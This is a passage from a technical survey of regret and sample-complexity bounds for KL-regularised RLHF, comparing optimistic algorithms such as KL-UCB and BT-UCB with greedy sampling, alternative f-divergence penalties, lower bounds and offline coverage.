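The method does not give logarithmic regret as it stands, because $\pi_{\text{mid}}$ can be suboptimal by up to $1/(2\eta)$ in every round of the second stage, and the learner does not update it until the stage is over.

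### KL-UCB

The algorithm of February 2025 updates its policy after every label and makes no assumption about coverage. Zhao and colleagues call it KL-UCB, for "upper confidence bound". (An older bandit algorithm without a KL penalty has the same name.) It also uses numerical ratings, and each round has four steps:

1. A prompt arrives, the current policy writes one response, and a person rates it. The rating is the true reward plus random noise.
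2. The learner fits the reward $\hat r$ to all ratings so far by least squares.
3. It calculates a bonus for each response, $b(x,a)=\min\{1,\;\beta\,U(x,a)\}$, where $U$ is the uncertainty score behind the eluder dimension, restricted to candidates that still fit the data.
4. The next policy is the Gibbs policy of $\hat r+b$.

The constant $\beta$ has to be large enough for the bonus to cover any underestimate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared errors of $\hat r$ on past responses never add up to more than $8\log(NT/\delta)$. By the definition of $U$, the error on a new response is then at most $\beta U$ if $\beta^2=16\log(NT/\delta)$. (The printed theorem omits the square on $\beta$, but the proof uses it.) With this choice, $\hat r+b$ is at least the true reward on every response.

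### The proof in four steps

Let $\Delta=\hat r+b-r^*$ be the error of the optimistic reward behind the current policy $\pi_t$. The proof starts by writing the loss exactly, using the normalising constants of the two Gibbs policies. For one prompt,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)=\frac1\eta\log Z_{r^*}-\frac1\eta\log Z_{\hat r+b}+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\Delta].$$

Since $\hat r+b\ge r^*$, the second constant is at least as large as the first, so the difference between the first two terms is at most zero. Dropping this difference would leave $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\Delta]\le2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[b]$, and summing the bonuses would give $\sqrt T$ regret. Keeping it preserves the cancellation that makes the loss second order.

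Next comes the mean-value step from the squared-error lemma. For some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\le\eta\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}[\Delta^2].$$

As before, the average is over a policy that nobody can sample from.

Optimism removes this obstacle. The derivative of $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}[\Delta^2]$ with respect to $\gamma$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}[\Delta^2]+\eta\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\gamma}(\Delta,\Delta^2).$$

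When $\Delta$ is never negative, $\Delta$ and $\Delta^2$ rise together, so their covariance cannot be negative and the whole expression increases with $\gamma$. It is therefore largest at $\gamma=1$, where $\pi_\gamma$ is the policy that the learner actually used:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\le\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\Delta^2].$$

An example shows why the errors must not be negative. Let $\eta=10$, and suppose that $\pi_0$ gives responses A and B equally often. The learner knows that A has reward 0.5. B has reward 1, but the learner estimates it as 0. The learner therefore gives B only 0.7% of the time, loses 0.49 per round, and collects little data that would correct the underestimate. Its average squared error over its own responses is 0.0067, so the right-hand side above would be 0.067, far below the true loss. If instead B has reward 0 and the learner estimates it as 1, the loss is again 0.49,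 but the learner gives B 99.3% of the time and can detect the error from the ratings almost immediately.

The last step adds up the rounds. The estimate is within $b$ of the truth, so $\Delta$ is at most $2b$ and each round's loss is at most $4\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[b^2]$. The squared bonus is at most $\beta^2\min(1,U^2)$, and by definition the eluder dimension $d$ limits the sum of $\min(1,U^2)$ over any sequence of responses. (A standard concentration inequality connects the responses drawn with the averages in the bound.) The result is

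$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=O\big(\eta\,d\,\log(NT/\delta)\big).$$

### The size of the bound

For linear rewards, the bound is of order $\log^2T$ rather than $\log T$, because $d$ grows with $\log T$, and so does $\log N$ when the learner approximates a continuous class more finely as $T$ grows. For a single prompt with $K$ unrelated responses, $d$ and $\log N$ are both about $K\log T$, which gives $\eta K^2\log^2T$. Ji and colleagues removed one factor of $K$ by analysing a variant of KL-UCB designed for this case.

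Averaging the policies turns the regret bound into a sample complexity of about $\eta d\log N/\varepsilon$. In the earlier example with $\eta=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, an eluder dimension of 50 gives 500,000 ratings before multiplying by $\log N$. That is more than the 110,000 for the two-stage method, whose bound doesn't depend on the eluder dimension. KL-UCB has the advantage when coverage is poor. If $D^2$ were 100,000, the first stage alone would need 10 million ratings, while KL-UCB's bound would not change.

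The constants in the proof are large, giving a bound of roughly $64\,\eta d\log(NT/\delta)$, or $160{,}000\,\eta$ when $d$ and the logarithm are both 50. Keeping the original model loses at most $\eta/8$ per round, so the guarantee cannot improve on that until about 1.28 million rounds. The bound describes how regret grows, but it would poorly predict how many labels a real project needs.

The KL-UCB bound also assumes that the true reward function is one of the $N$ candidates. If even the best candidate is wrong by up to $\zeta$ on some responses, its Gibbs policy can lose about $\eta\zeta^2/2$ per round, so regret grows in proportion to $T$ again. At $\eta=1$ and $\zeta=0.1$, that is about 5,000 over a million rounds. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the optimistic approach to this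 case. Its regret bound adds terms for the misspecification and matches the KL-UCB bound when $\zeta$ is zero. However, the method's bonus takes $\zeta$ as an input, so a developer would have to know how wrong the reward class is.

The bonus can also be hard to compute. It has a simple formula for linear rewards, but in general the learner has to search over pairs of candidate reward functions to find the largest disagreement on each response. Later work showed that greedy sampling, which uses no bonus, also achieves logarithmic regret, but with a worse dependence on $\eta$.

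### Comparisons instead of ratings

Zhao and colleagues chose ratings because newer applications often have an absolute score, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. They wrote that known techniques would extend the result to comparisons. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove such a result for comparisons in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, covering a wide class of penalties that includes KL.

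Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of reward, so no bonus can guarantee that the estimated reward is above the true reward. But the estimate only has to be above the true reward plus some constant for each prompt, since the constant does not affect the Gibbs policy. Wu and colleagues define a bonus $b_t(x,a,a')$ for the uncertainty about the difference in reward between two responses. The bonus for a single response $a$ is the average of $b_t(x,a,a')$ over responses $a'$ from the current policy $\pi_t$. This makes the estimate optimistic about how $a$ compares with the current policy's typical response.

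In the next round, $\pi_{t+1}$ writes the first response and $\pi_t$ writes the second. With the KL penalty, the loss satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{t+1})\le4\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{t+1},\,a'\sim\pi_t}\big[b_t(x,a,a')^2\big].$$

People compare exactly the pairs in this average, so each round's label reduces the uncertainty that bounded that round's loss. The squared bonuses can be summed as before, except that the eluder dimension is now defined on pairs. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound again has order $\eta d\log(NT/\delta)$. For wider ranges, the constant grows exponentially with the range.

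Taking the second response from the previous policy also keeps the combined regret of both responses logarithmic, because the second response's regret is the same sum shifted by one round. If the second response always came from $\pi_0$, the same argument would work with the bonus averaged over $\pi_0$, but the combined regret would no longer be logarithmic.

### Several steps

In a conversation with several turns, a response affects what the user writes next. Zhao and colleagues (2025) handle this setting with KL-LSVI-UCB, an algorithm for tasks with $H$ steps in which the state (here, the conversation so far) changes randomly, with probabilities that depend on the response. LSVI stands for least-squares value iteration.

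The optimal policy at each step is still a Gibbs policy, but the reward in the exponent becomes $Q^*_h(s,a)$. This is the total regularised reward expected from giving response $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and acting optimally afterwards. The algorithm estimates it backwards from the last step. At each step it fits a function $\hat f_h$ by least squares to the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and adds an uncertainty bonus to obtain $\hat Q_h$. The value of a state is the softened maximum

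$$\hat V_h(s)=\frac1\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}\big[e^{\eta\hat Q_h(s,a)}\big].$$

The function class must contain $Q^*_h$ and, for any estimate of $Q^*_{h+1}$, the exact target of the backward step. This assumption, called *Bellman completeness*, is stronger than assuming that the class contains the true reward.

The proof replaces the optimal policy with the learned one a step at a time, using intermediate policies that follow the learned policy for the first $h$ steps and the optimal policy afterwards. Consecutive policies differ in a single step, so comparing them is a bandit problem with reward $Q^*$. The KL-UCB argument bounds the loss from that step by $\eta\,\mathbb{E}[(\hat Q_h-Q^*_h)^2]$, where the expectation is taken under the learned policy.

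The error $\hat Q_h-Q^*_h$ accumulates the fitting errors of all the remaining steps. The square of a sum of up to $H$ errors can be $H$ times the sum of their squares, and there are $H$ such losses to add up. These two factors produce the $H^2$ in the result:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=O\big(\eta H^2 d\log(N'TH/\delta)\big).$$

Here $d$ is the sum of the eluder dimensions across steps, so it usually also grows with $H$. $N'$ counts combinations of value functions and bonuses. The theorem assumes total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, converting the bound at a fixed $\eta$ adds another factor of $H^2$, although a footnote in the paper suggests that multiplying by $H$ is enough. Zhao and colleagues leave improving the dependence on $H$ to future work.

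Writing a single response also involves many steps if each token counts as one. With 100 tokens, $H^2$ would be 10,000. This factor is avoidable because the next state is always the text so far plus the chosen token, with no randomness in the transition. The label applies to the complete response, and the KL divergence of the complete response equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Treating the whole response as one action therefore gives the same objective with $H=1$, so the bandit version is enough. The difficulty of choosing the tokens moves into the sampling step, which the regret bound assumes can be carried out.

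### Is KL special?

KL divergence is one of many ways to measure how far a policy $\pi$ is from $\pi_0$. Let $w=\pi(a|x)/\pi_0(a|x)$ be the factor by which $\pi$ changes the probability of a response. An *f-divergence* is the average of $f(w)$ over responses from $\pi_0$, for some convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. The KL penalty corresponds to $f(w)=w\log w$, and the forward KL divergence to $f(w)=-\log w$.

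Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a regret bound of order $\eta\,C\,d\log(NT/\delta)$ for a broad class of these penalties, where only the constant $C$ depends on the penalty. The optimal policy satisfies $f'(w)=\eta(r-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\lambda$ fixed, a small reward error $\Delta$ changes $w$ by about $\eta\Delta/f''(w)$, so a more sharply curved penalty makes the policy less sensitive to errors. Dividing this sensitivity by its value under KL gives $1/(w f''(w))$, and $C$ is the largest value of this ratio over all responses and all candidate rewards, including mixtures of candidates.

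| Penalty | $f(w)$ | Sensitivity relative to KL |
|---|---|---|
| KL | $w\log w$ | $1$ |
| KL plus chi-squared | $w\log w+(w-1)^2$ | $1/(1+2w)$ |
| Jensen–Shannon | $w\log w-(w+1)\log\frac{w+1}{2}$ | $1+w$ |
| Forward KL | $-\log w$ | $w$ |

Other regularisers can also give logarithmic regret, but with KL, $C$ equals 1 whatever the original model $\pi_0$ is. With forward KL, $C$ can be very large. Suppose that $\eta=10$ and that one rare response has reward 1 while all others have reward 0. The optimal policy under forward KL gives the rare response about 90% of the time, almost regardless of how rare it was under $\pi_0$. If $\pi_0$ gives it 1% of the time, $C$ is at least 90. If $\pi_0$ gives it once in a million draws, $C$ is at least 900,000, and a logarithmic bound with such a large multiplier has little value.

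This happens because $-\log w$ becomes nearly flat when $w$ is large. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, describe it as strictly but not strongly convex, so many earlier proofs do not apply. They use a different argument to reach a $1/\varepsilon$ rate with a fixed dataset. Their bound still grows with the largest ratio $w$, but only for the optimal policy, not for every candidate reward.

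The theorem of Wu and colleagues excludes total variation, for which $f(w)=\frac12|w-1|$. This function has no curvature except for a kink at $w=1$, so moving probability from one response to a better one adds $1/\eta$ per unit to the penalty, however much has already moved. The optimal policy therefore moves all of it or none, and switches abruptly when the difference in reward crosses $1/\eta$, much like a learner that maximises reward alone. A small error near this threshold causes a loss proportional to the error.

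They also exclude the pure chi-squared penalty, $(w-1)^2$, because its optimal policy can give some responses zero probability, and their formula for the policy fails in that case. This exclusion looks more like a limit of the proof, since the penalty is strongly convex and earlier work cited by Zhao, Ji and colleagues establishes $1/\varepsilon$ rates for all strongly convex $f$ in the offline setting.

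Wu and colleagues also propose an algorithm that needs no bonus. For at most half of the pairs, it samples both responses in proportion to how sensitive their probabilities are to reward errors, which under KL means sampling from the current policy. For the other pairs, it draws one response from a modified policy that favours high estimated rewards and one from a policy that favours low ones, in case an early estimate is badly wrong. The shortfall is guaranteed to shrink like $1/T$ only in the limit of many rounds. In simulations with ten responses and a reward with 25 parameters, this algorithm did better than the optimistic one, and greedy sampling was competitive with both.

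In the same simulations, adding the chi-squared term to KL led to smaller shortfalls than KL alone, as expected from the smaller $C$. The smaller shortfalls do not show that the combined penalty produces a better model, because each shortfall is relative to the best policy under its own penalty. Adding a term at the same $\eta$ strengthens the penalty and keeps the optimal policy closer to $\pi_0$, so there is less to learn and less reward to gain.

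## How the strength of the penalty sets the achievable regret

Upper bounds limit the regret of a particular algorithm, while lower bounds show how much regret is unavoidable for any algorithm. For the KL-regularised objective, these bounds nearly match in the simplest setting. Regret grows like $\eta\log T$ when the penalty is strong and like $\sqrt T$ when it is weak, and the boundary between strong and weak moves as the learner collects more data.

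### The least data any learner needs

In November 2024, Zhao and colleagues proved that, for any learner, there is a problem on which it needs a number of labels of order at least

$$\min\Big\{\frac{\eta\log N}{\varepsilon},\;\frac{\log N}{\varepsilon^2}\Big\}$$

to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. The bound is the same for ratings and for comparisons, and it holds when $\eta>4$ and $\varepsilon<1/256$.

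Ji and colleagues describe the hard problem as a bandit with two responses per prompt, in which $\log N$ comes entirely from the number of prompts. A simplified version produces both terms. Suppose there are $S$ equally common prompts, and $\pi_0$ gives each response half the time. The first response has reward $1/2$, and the second has either $1/2+g$ or $1/2-g$, independently for each prompt. That makes $2^S$ possible reward functions, so $\log N$ is about $0.7S$.

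Labels for one prompt give no information about another, and telling the two cases apart takes about $1/g^2$ labels per prompt. With far fewer than $S/g^2$ labels in total, the learner can do little better than keep $\pi_0$. Keeping $\pi_0$ loses about $\eta g^2/8$ when $\eta g$ is small and nearly $g/2$ when $\eta g$ is large. Setting this loss equal to $\varepsilon$, solving for $g$ and substituting into $S/g^2$ gives about $S\eta/(8\varepsilon)$ labels when $\eta g$ is small and $S/(4\varepsilon^2)$ when it is large.

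The two terms in the minimum are equal at $\varepsilon=1/\eta$. When $\varepsilon$ is larger, the relevant reward differences push the Gibbs policy almost entirely to one response, so the penalty hardly helps. The penalty keeps the policy close to an even split when $\varepsilon$ is smaller, and the regret from a wrong guess then scales only with the square of the reward difference. At $\eta=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound is $10{,}000\log N$ labels, compared with $1{,}000{,}000\log N$ without the penalty. Since the theorem covers only $\varepsilon$ below 1/256, the classical term can be smaller only if $\eta$ exceeds 256.

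The two-stage method reaches this limit up to a constant factor, but only when $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/(\eta D^2)$, because its first stage needs a fixed number of samples that depends on coverage but not on $\varepsilon$. In the simplified problem $D^2=2S$, so with $S=500$ prompts and $\eta=10$, this threshold is about $0.0001$.

### Regret with K fixed responses

Ji and colleagues study regret in the simplest online problem, with one prompt, $K$ unrelated responses and numerical ratings. They prove that KL-UCB, the algorithm that adds an uncertainty bonus to each estimated reward, has regret of order

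$$\eta K\log^2T\;\text{ if }\eta\le\sqrt{T/K},\qquad \sqrt{KT\log T}\;\text{ if }\eta\ge\sqrt{T/K},$$

leaving out logarithms of $K$ and of the failure probability. Their lower bounds show that no algorithm can improve on either rate by more than logarithmic factors.

The condition $\eta\le\sqrt{T/K}$ is equivalent to $T\ge\eta^2K$, so the logarithmic phase begins after about $\eta^2K$ rounds. With four responses, that is 400 rounds at $\eta=10$ and 40,000 at $\eta=100$. Any fixed penalty therefore leads to logarithmic regret eventually, but a weaker penalty (larger $\eta$) delays it. Regret can reach about $\eta K$ before the logarithmic phase begins, and then grows by roughly $\eta K$ times a logarithm.

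Ordinary bandits can also have logarithmic regret when one response is better than the rest by a fixed margin. Ji and colleagues trace the first logarithmic lower bound to Lai and Robbins in 1985. In those results, the multiplier on the logarithm grows without limit as the margin shrinks. With the penalty, a single logarithmic bound holds for all reward functions.

### The peeling argument

For a response with $n$ ratings, the bonus in this version of KL-UCB is $\sqrt{2\log(TK/\delta)/n}$. The general theorem for KL-UCB gives $K^2$ instead of $K$ because it covers the whole reward function with one confidence statement, whose width involves $\log N\approx K\log T$. Estimating each response's reward separately avoids this. The squared-error argument then bounds the regret by $\eta X$ times a logarithm, where

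$$X=\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_t}\Big[\frac{1}{n_t(a)}\Big]$$

and $n_t(a)$ is the number of ratings of $a$ before round $t$, counted as 1 if there are none.

For the responses that the policy draws, the sum is at most about $K\log T$, as in the eluder dimension example with one active feature per response. But $X$ averages over all the responses the policy could have drawn, and the usual inequality for the difference between $X$ and the sum allows an error of order $\sqrt T$, which is too large for a logarithmic bound.

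Freedman's inequality allows a smaller error when the total variance is small, and here the total variance is at most $X$ itself. The difficulty is that this inequality needs a cap on the variance chosen in advance, and $X$ depends on the data. Ji and colleagues apply it separately with caps of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $T$, which takes only about $\log_2T$ applications, and afterwards use the cap closest to the real value of $X$. This "peeling" gives

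$$X\le K\log T+c\sqrt X,$$

where $c$ is logarithmic, so $X$ cannot be much larger than $K\log T$. For example, if $K\log T=100$ and $c=5$, then $X$ is at most 164.

Wang and colleagues use a shorter argument for a similar step in a different proof. For any sequence of random quantities between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the sum of their conditional expectations is at most 1.58 times the realised sum plus $\log(1/\delta)$. Applying this inequality to $1/n_t$ bounds $X$ directly, without peeling.

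Either way, the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of $\log T$. Ji and colleagues conjecture that this gap comes mostly from requiring every reward estimate to be accurate in all $T$ rounds at once, and that analysing average regret could close it.

### Why no algorithm can do much better

When the penalty is weak, the lower bound uses the pair of reward functions described earlier, in which one response has reward $g$ and another has reward 0 or $2g$. Among the other $K-1$ responses, at least one gets no more than $T/(K-1)$ draws on average. That is too few to detect a change in its reward if $g$ is about $\sqrt{K/T}$. Failing to detect the change adds about $g$ to the regret per round, or about $\sqrt{KT}$ in total.

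Under a strong penalty, the same construction gives total regret of only about $\eta$, with no factor of $K$. Ji and colleagues therefore make half of the responses uncertain, each with reward independently set to $1/2+g$ or $1/2-g$, and give the other half reward $1/2$. At round $t$, with $g=\sqrt{K/t}$, the learner still cannot determine which reward applies for a constant fraction of the uncertain responses. Each of these unresolved responses adds about $\eta g^2/K$ to the regret in that round, so together they add about $\eta g^2=\eta K/t$.

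Adding up $\eta K/t$ produces the logarithm. The sum starts at $t=\eta^2K$, because the squared cost applies only while $\eta g$ is at most about 1, so the result is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\ge c\,\eta K\log\frac{T}{\eta^2K}$$

for some constant $c>0$. One problem remains, since $g$ shrinks as $t$ grows and the learner has to face the same reward function in every round. Ji and colleagues solve this by drawing the uncertain rewards uniformly from a fixed interval. For every $t$, the interval divides into pairs of values $2g$ apart, so a single random problem is hard at all scales simultaneously.

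Their simulation shows regret changing from square-root to logarithmic growth. It uses four responses with rewards $\Delta$, $2\Delta$, 0 and 0, runs KL-UCB for a million rounds and takes the highest regret over many values of $\Delta$. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the curve without a penalty has a slope of 1/2 after the first 100 rounds, which matches square-root growth. With a penalty, the slope falls over time, and sooner for smaller $\eta$. At $\eta=500$, the largest finite value tested, the logarithmic phase should in theory begin at exactly a million rounds, when the run ends.

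A bound proportional to the number of possible responses, $K$, is useless for text. For language models, we need results in which labels for some responses help predict the rewards of others.

### Greedy sampling

The loop at the start of the first section, which uses no uncertainty bonus, is greedy sampling for comparisons. Wu and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they proved a regret bound of order $\eta e^{2\eta}d\log(NT/\delta)$, where $d$ is the eluder dimension for pairs. (The theorem as printed has only $e^\eta$ in place of $\eta e^{2\eta}$; the full expression is in the appendix.)

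In September 2026, Wang and colleagues removed the eluder dimension with a shorter proof. Let $e_t(x,a,a')$ be the error in the estimated reward difference between responses $a$ and $a'$ in round $t$.

1. For each prompt, shift the estimated reward so that its average error over $\pi_0$'s responses is zero. The shift leaves the policy unchanged. The squared-error lemma then bounds the loss in round $t$ by $\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\gamma,\,a'\sim\pi_0}[e_t^2]$, where $\pi_\gamma$ is the Gibbs policy of a reward between the true one and the estimate.
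2. Maximum likelihood fits the past well. With probability at least $1-\delta$, in every round,
$$\sum_{i<t}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_i,\,a'\sim\pi_0}[e_t^2]\le24e^2\log\frac{2NT^3}{\delta}.$$
3. Since $\pi_\gamma$ and every past policy $\pi_i$ are Gibbs policies of rewards between 0 and 1, $\pi_\gamma$ gives any response at most $e^{2\eta}$ times as often as $\pi_i$ did. The average in step 1 is therefore at most $e^{2\eta}$ times the mean of the $t-1$ averages in step 2.
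4. The loss in round $t$ is at most $\frac{24\,\eta\,e^{2+2\eta}}{t-1}\log\frac{2NT^3}{\delta}$. Since $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{T-1}$ is at most $1+\log T$,
$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=O\Big(\eta\,e^{2\eta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}\Big).$$

The proof does not need the eluder dimension because the learner cannot move to responses that its past policies never gave. The regret bound therefore depends only on $\eta$, $\log N$ and $T$, even for a reward class with a very large eluder dimension, such as the single ReLU neuron.

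The proof shows no benefit from sampling from an improving policy. If both responses came from $\pi_0$, step 3 would need only the factor $e^\eta$, and the guarantee for the learned policy would be better. The proof therefore cannot explain the advantage of online collection that Ziegler and his co-authors observed in summarisation.

The exponential factor reaches about $5\times10^8$ at $\eta=10$, and the other constants are also large. Keeping the original model guarantees a loss of at most $\eta/8$ per round. With $\log N=50$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\eta=1$, the bound improves on that guarantee only after about 19 million rounds. If $\eta$ is raised to 10, the bound exceeds even the trivial limit of 1 per round for the first five quadrillion rounds.

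Greedy sampling does far better than this in small experiments. Wu and colleagues simulated comparisons with six responses and a reward with 25 parameters. At $\eta=1$, regret grew at similar rates for greedy sampling and two optimistic variants, and was slightly higher for greedy sampling by the end. Greedy sampling also converged at $\eta=2$ and at $\eta=3$, the largest value they tried, where the exponential factor is only 403.

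### Whether the exponential factor is necessary

Wu and colleagues left open whether the regret of greedy sampling really has an exponential factor or whether the factor comes only from the proof. A small example shows that some exponential dependence is real. Suppose that $\pi_0$ gives a rare response with probability $e^{-\eta/2}$ and a common one otherwise. The learner has two candidate reward functions. The true one assigns reward 1 to the rare response and 0 to the common response, while the other assigns 0 to both.

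At $\eta=20$, $\pi_0$ gives the rare response about once in 22,000 draws. If the learner's estimate is the false candidate, its policy is $\pi_0$, which loses about 0.5 per round. Both responses in each round then come from $\pi_0$, so a person first compares the rare response with the common one after about 11,000 rounds on average. By then the regret is about 5,500.

This can happen even if the learner starts with the right candidate. It would then give the rare response almost always, but that response loses its first comparison with the common one 27% of the time. A single such loss makes the false candidate more likely, and the learner goes back to $\pi_0$. Expected regret over a long run therefore grows at least in proportion to $e^{\eta/2}$, even with only two candidates. An optimistic learner would keep trying the rare response until several labels had counted against it. The exact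 growth rate for greedy sampling, somewhere between $e^{\eta/2}$ and $e^{2\eta}$, is still unknown.

### Exploring with the second response

Wang and colleagues also analyse BT-UCB, which leaves the greedy policy for the first response unchanged and explores with the second. Given the first response $a^1$, it searches for the $a^2$ that maximises the pair's uncertainty score. In the example above, it would compare the rare response with the common one from the first round.

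For each prompt, the range of the reward error is its largest value over all responses minus its smallest. The variance of the error is at most a quarter of the squared range, so the loss is at most $\eta/8$ times the squared range. Whichever response comes first, some second response has an error that differs from the first's by at least half the range, and the uncertainty score of the pair that BT-UCB picks bounds this difference. Each label reduces the same uncertainty that bounds the loss, and the eluder dimension limits the total uncertainty over all rounds. The regret is therefore of order $\eta d\log(NT/\delta)$. It has no exponential factor because the proof never converts an average under one policy into an average under another.

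When the penalty is very weak, bounding the loss by the range instead of its square gives a regret of order $\sqrt{dT\log(NT/\delta)}$, which does not depend on $\eta$. The table lists the results without constants or dependence on $\delta$. The conditions in its last three rows show roughly where each of those three bounds is the smallest.

| Feedback and reward class | Learner | Regret | Range of η |
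|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, K unrelated responses | KL-UCB | at most $\eta K\log^2T$ | $\eta\le\sqrt{T/K}$ |
| | Any | at least $\eta K\log\frac{T}{\eta^2K}$ | $\eta\le\sqrt{T/K}$ |
| | KL-UCB | at most $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ | $\eta\ge\sqrt{T/K}$ |
| | Any | at least $\sqrt{KT}/\log K$ | $\eta\ge\sqrt{T/K}$, $K\ge9$ |
| Comparisons, general class | Greedy sampling | at most $\eta e^{2\eta}\log T\log(NT)$ | $e^{2\eta}\log T\le d$ |
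| | BT-UCB | at most $\eta d\log(NT)$ | between the other two |
| | BT-UCB | at most $\sqrt{dT\log(NT)}$ | $\eta\ge\sqrt{T/d}$ |

Greedy sampling has the better guarantee only over a narrow range of $\eta$, which widens only slowly as the eluder dimension grows. After a million rounds, the range extends to about $\eta=2.1$ if the dimension is 1,000 and to about 5.6 if it is a million.

For a general class, nobody has proved that regret must depend on the eluder dimension. The lower bound of Zhao and colleagues contains only $\eta\log N/\varepsilon$, and averaging the policies that greedy sampling produces gives a matching rate at any fixed $\eta$, up to logarithms and a factor of $e^{2\eta}$. But the lower bound covers $\eta>4$, where that factor is at least about 3,000.

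BT-UCB is also much harder to run. In every round, it has to maximise an uncertainty score over all possible responses, and each score is a maximum over pairs of reward functions. This search is infeasible for text, whereas greedy sampling needs only the fitting and sampling steps that every method shares.

### A test with five reward functions

Wang and colleagues compared greedy sampling with KL-UCB, which adds an uncertainty bonus, in a synthetic problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. They ran each method for 5,000 rounds with 10 random seeds, at ten values of $\eta$ from 0.5 to 2,000. The feedback was numerical ratings, so BT-UCB remains untested. Greedy sampling had much lower regret at small and moderate $\eta$. As $\eta$ rose, it sometimes kept choosing poor responses, and KL-UCB eventually had lower regret.

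The pattern agrees with the theory in direction, but the experiment tests the rates only weakly. With nine combinations of prompt and response, the eluder dimension is at most about 75, so the bounds favour greedy sampling only up to about $\eta=1$. A learner with five candidate functions can also identify the true one exactly. Greedy sampling's regret then stops growing, so the experiment cannot confirm logarithmic growth. KL-UCB keeps adding its bonus even after identifying the true function. At the size the theorem requires, with $\delta=0.05$, the bonus can still be about 0.66 after 500 ratings of a response, which may explain much of greedy sampling's lead.

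### Which response the regret counts

The regret of both comparison algorithms is low partly because it doesn't count the second response. Greedy sampling draws that response from $\pi_0$. In the earlier example with three responses and $\eta=2$, counting it would add 0.164 per round, or 1,640 over 10,000 rounds. The second response can be even worse under BT-UCB, because the algorithm chooses it only for its uncertainty, without the KL limit that GSHF places on its enhancer.

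Greedy sampling does not need $\pi_0$ for the second response. Suppose both responses come from the current policy. In step 1 of the proof, shift the estimate so that its average error is zero under a past policy $\pi_i$ instead of $\pi_0$. The loss in round $t$ is then at most

$$\eta\,e^{2\eta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_i}(\Delta)=\tfrac12\,\eta\,e^{2\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{a,a'\sim\pi_i}[e_t^2],$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward error in round $t$. The right-hand side averages over exactly the pairs that people compared in round $i$, and the rest of the proof goes through. The factor of one half cancels the cost of counting two responses, so the combined regret has the same bound as before. A live service would do better to sample this way. The exponential factor remains, in line with the long stalls that Xie and colleagues proved for online DPO.

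### Judging only the top-ranked response

Even logarithmic regret can seem pessimistic given how well greedy methods work in practice. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, attributes the mismatch to how regret is defined. KL-regularised regret stops growing only when the whole distribution over responses is right, but a developer who uses the learned reward just to pick the best of several candidates needs only the top of the ranking to be right.

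Kang therefore analyses *temperature-zero regret*, the true reward of the best response minus that of the response with the highest learned reward. In the example with true rewards $(0,\,0.5,\,1)$ and estimates $(0,\,0.5,\,0.8)$, the ranking is correct, so the temperature-zero regret is zero, although the regularised loss is 0.0099. The learner still collects data by sampling from a Gibbs policy, and in Kang's online version people compare only responses from the current policy.

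Under this measure, the total expected regret of greedy sampling stays below a constant regardless of the number of rounds. With a fixed set of comparisons between responses from $\pi_0$, the expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so reaching regret $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons instead of $1/\varepsilon$.

The key assumption is that, under every candidate reward function, each prompt has a single best response that beats all others by at least a fixed margin. If the class of candidates also satisfies a compactness condition, any candidate whose top choices lose reward loses at least a fixed amount on average and predicts the labels worse than the true reward function does by at least a fixed amount. The probability that maximum likelihood selects such a candidate therefore falls exponentially with the number of labels, so these probabilities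 have a finite sum as labels accumulate.

These results are compatible with the lower bounds of Ji and colleagues, which use rewards only about $\sqrt{K/t}$ apart and so violate any fixed margin. A margin alone would not remove the $\log T$ from the regularised regret. When rewards can vary continuously, the Gibbs probabilities depend on the exact size of every reward difference, so the learner has to keep refining its estimates of those differences even after it has learned the ranking.

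Kang interprets the condition as a separation between the candidate responses that the original model supports. This fits multiple-choice tasks or short lists of distinct candidates better than open-ended text. An essay and the same essay with one word changed count as different responses, and the model supports both, but people would hardly ever prefer one to the other by a fixed margin. The constant can also be large, because the online analysis, like the greedy proof, relies on a bounded ratio between policies. Here the bound is $e^{2\eta B}$ for the ratio between the current policy and $\pi_0$, where $B$ is the largest absolute difference between a reward and $\pi_0$'s average reward.

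## Learning from a fixed dataset and the coverage it needs

A learner with a fixed dataset cannot ask for labels on the responses it is unsure about. In the simplest offline setting, the original model $\pi_0$ wrote all the responses in the data, so statistical theory bounds the reward error $\Delta$ only on average over $\pi_0$'s responses. The loss of a new policy depends on errors over other responses. For any policy $\pi$,

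$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta^2]\;\le\;\Big(\max_{x,a}\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\Delta^2].$$

If $\pi$ gives some response 60 times as often as $\pi_0$, the reward error under $\pi$ can be 60 times the error under $\pi_0$, which is the error that the data control. Offline theorems differ mainly in which policies must have a small ratio to $\pi_0$, and in whether the reward class allows a smaller error than the ratio suggests.

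### Coverage in one small example

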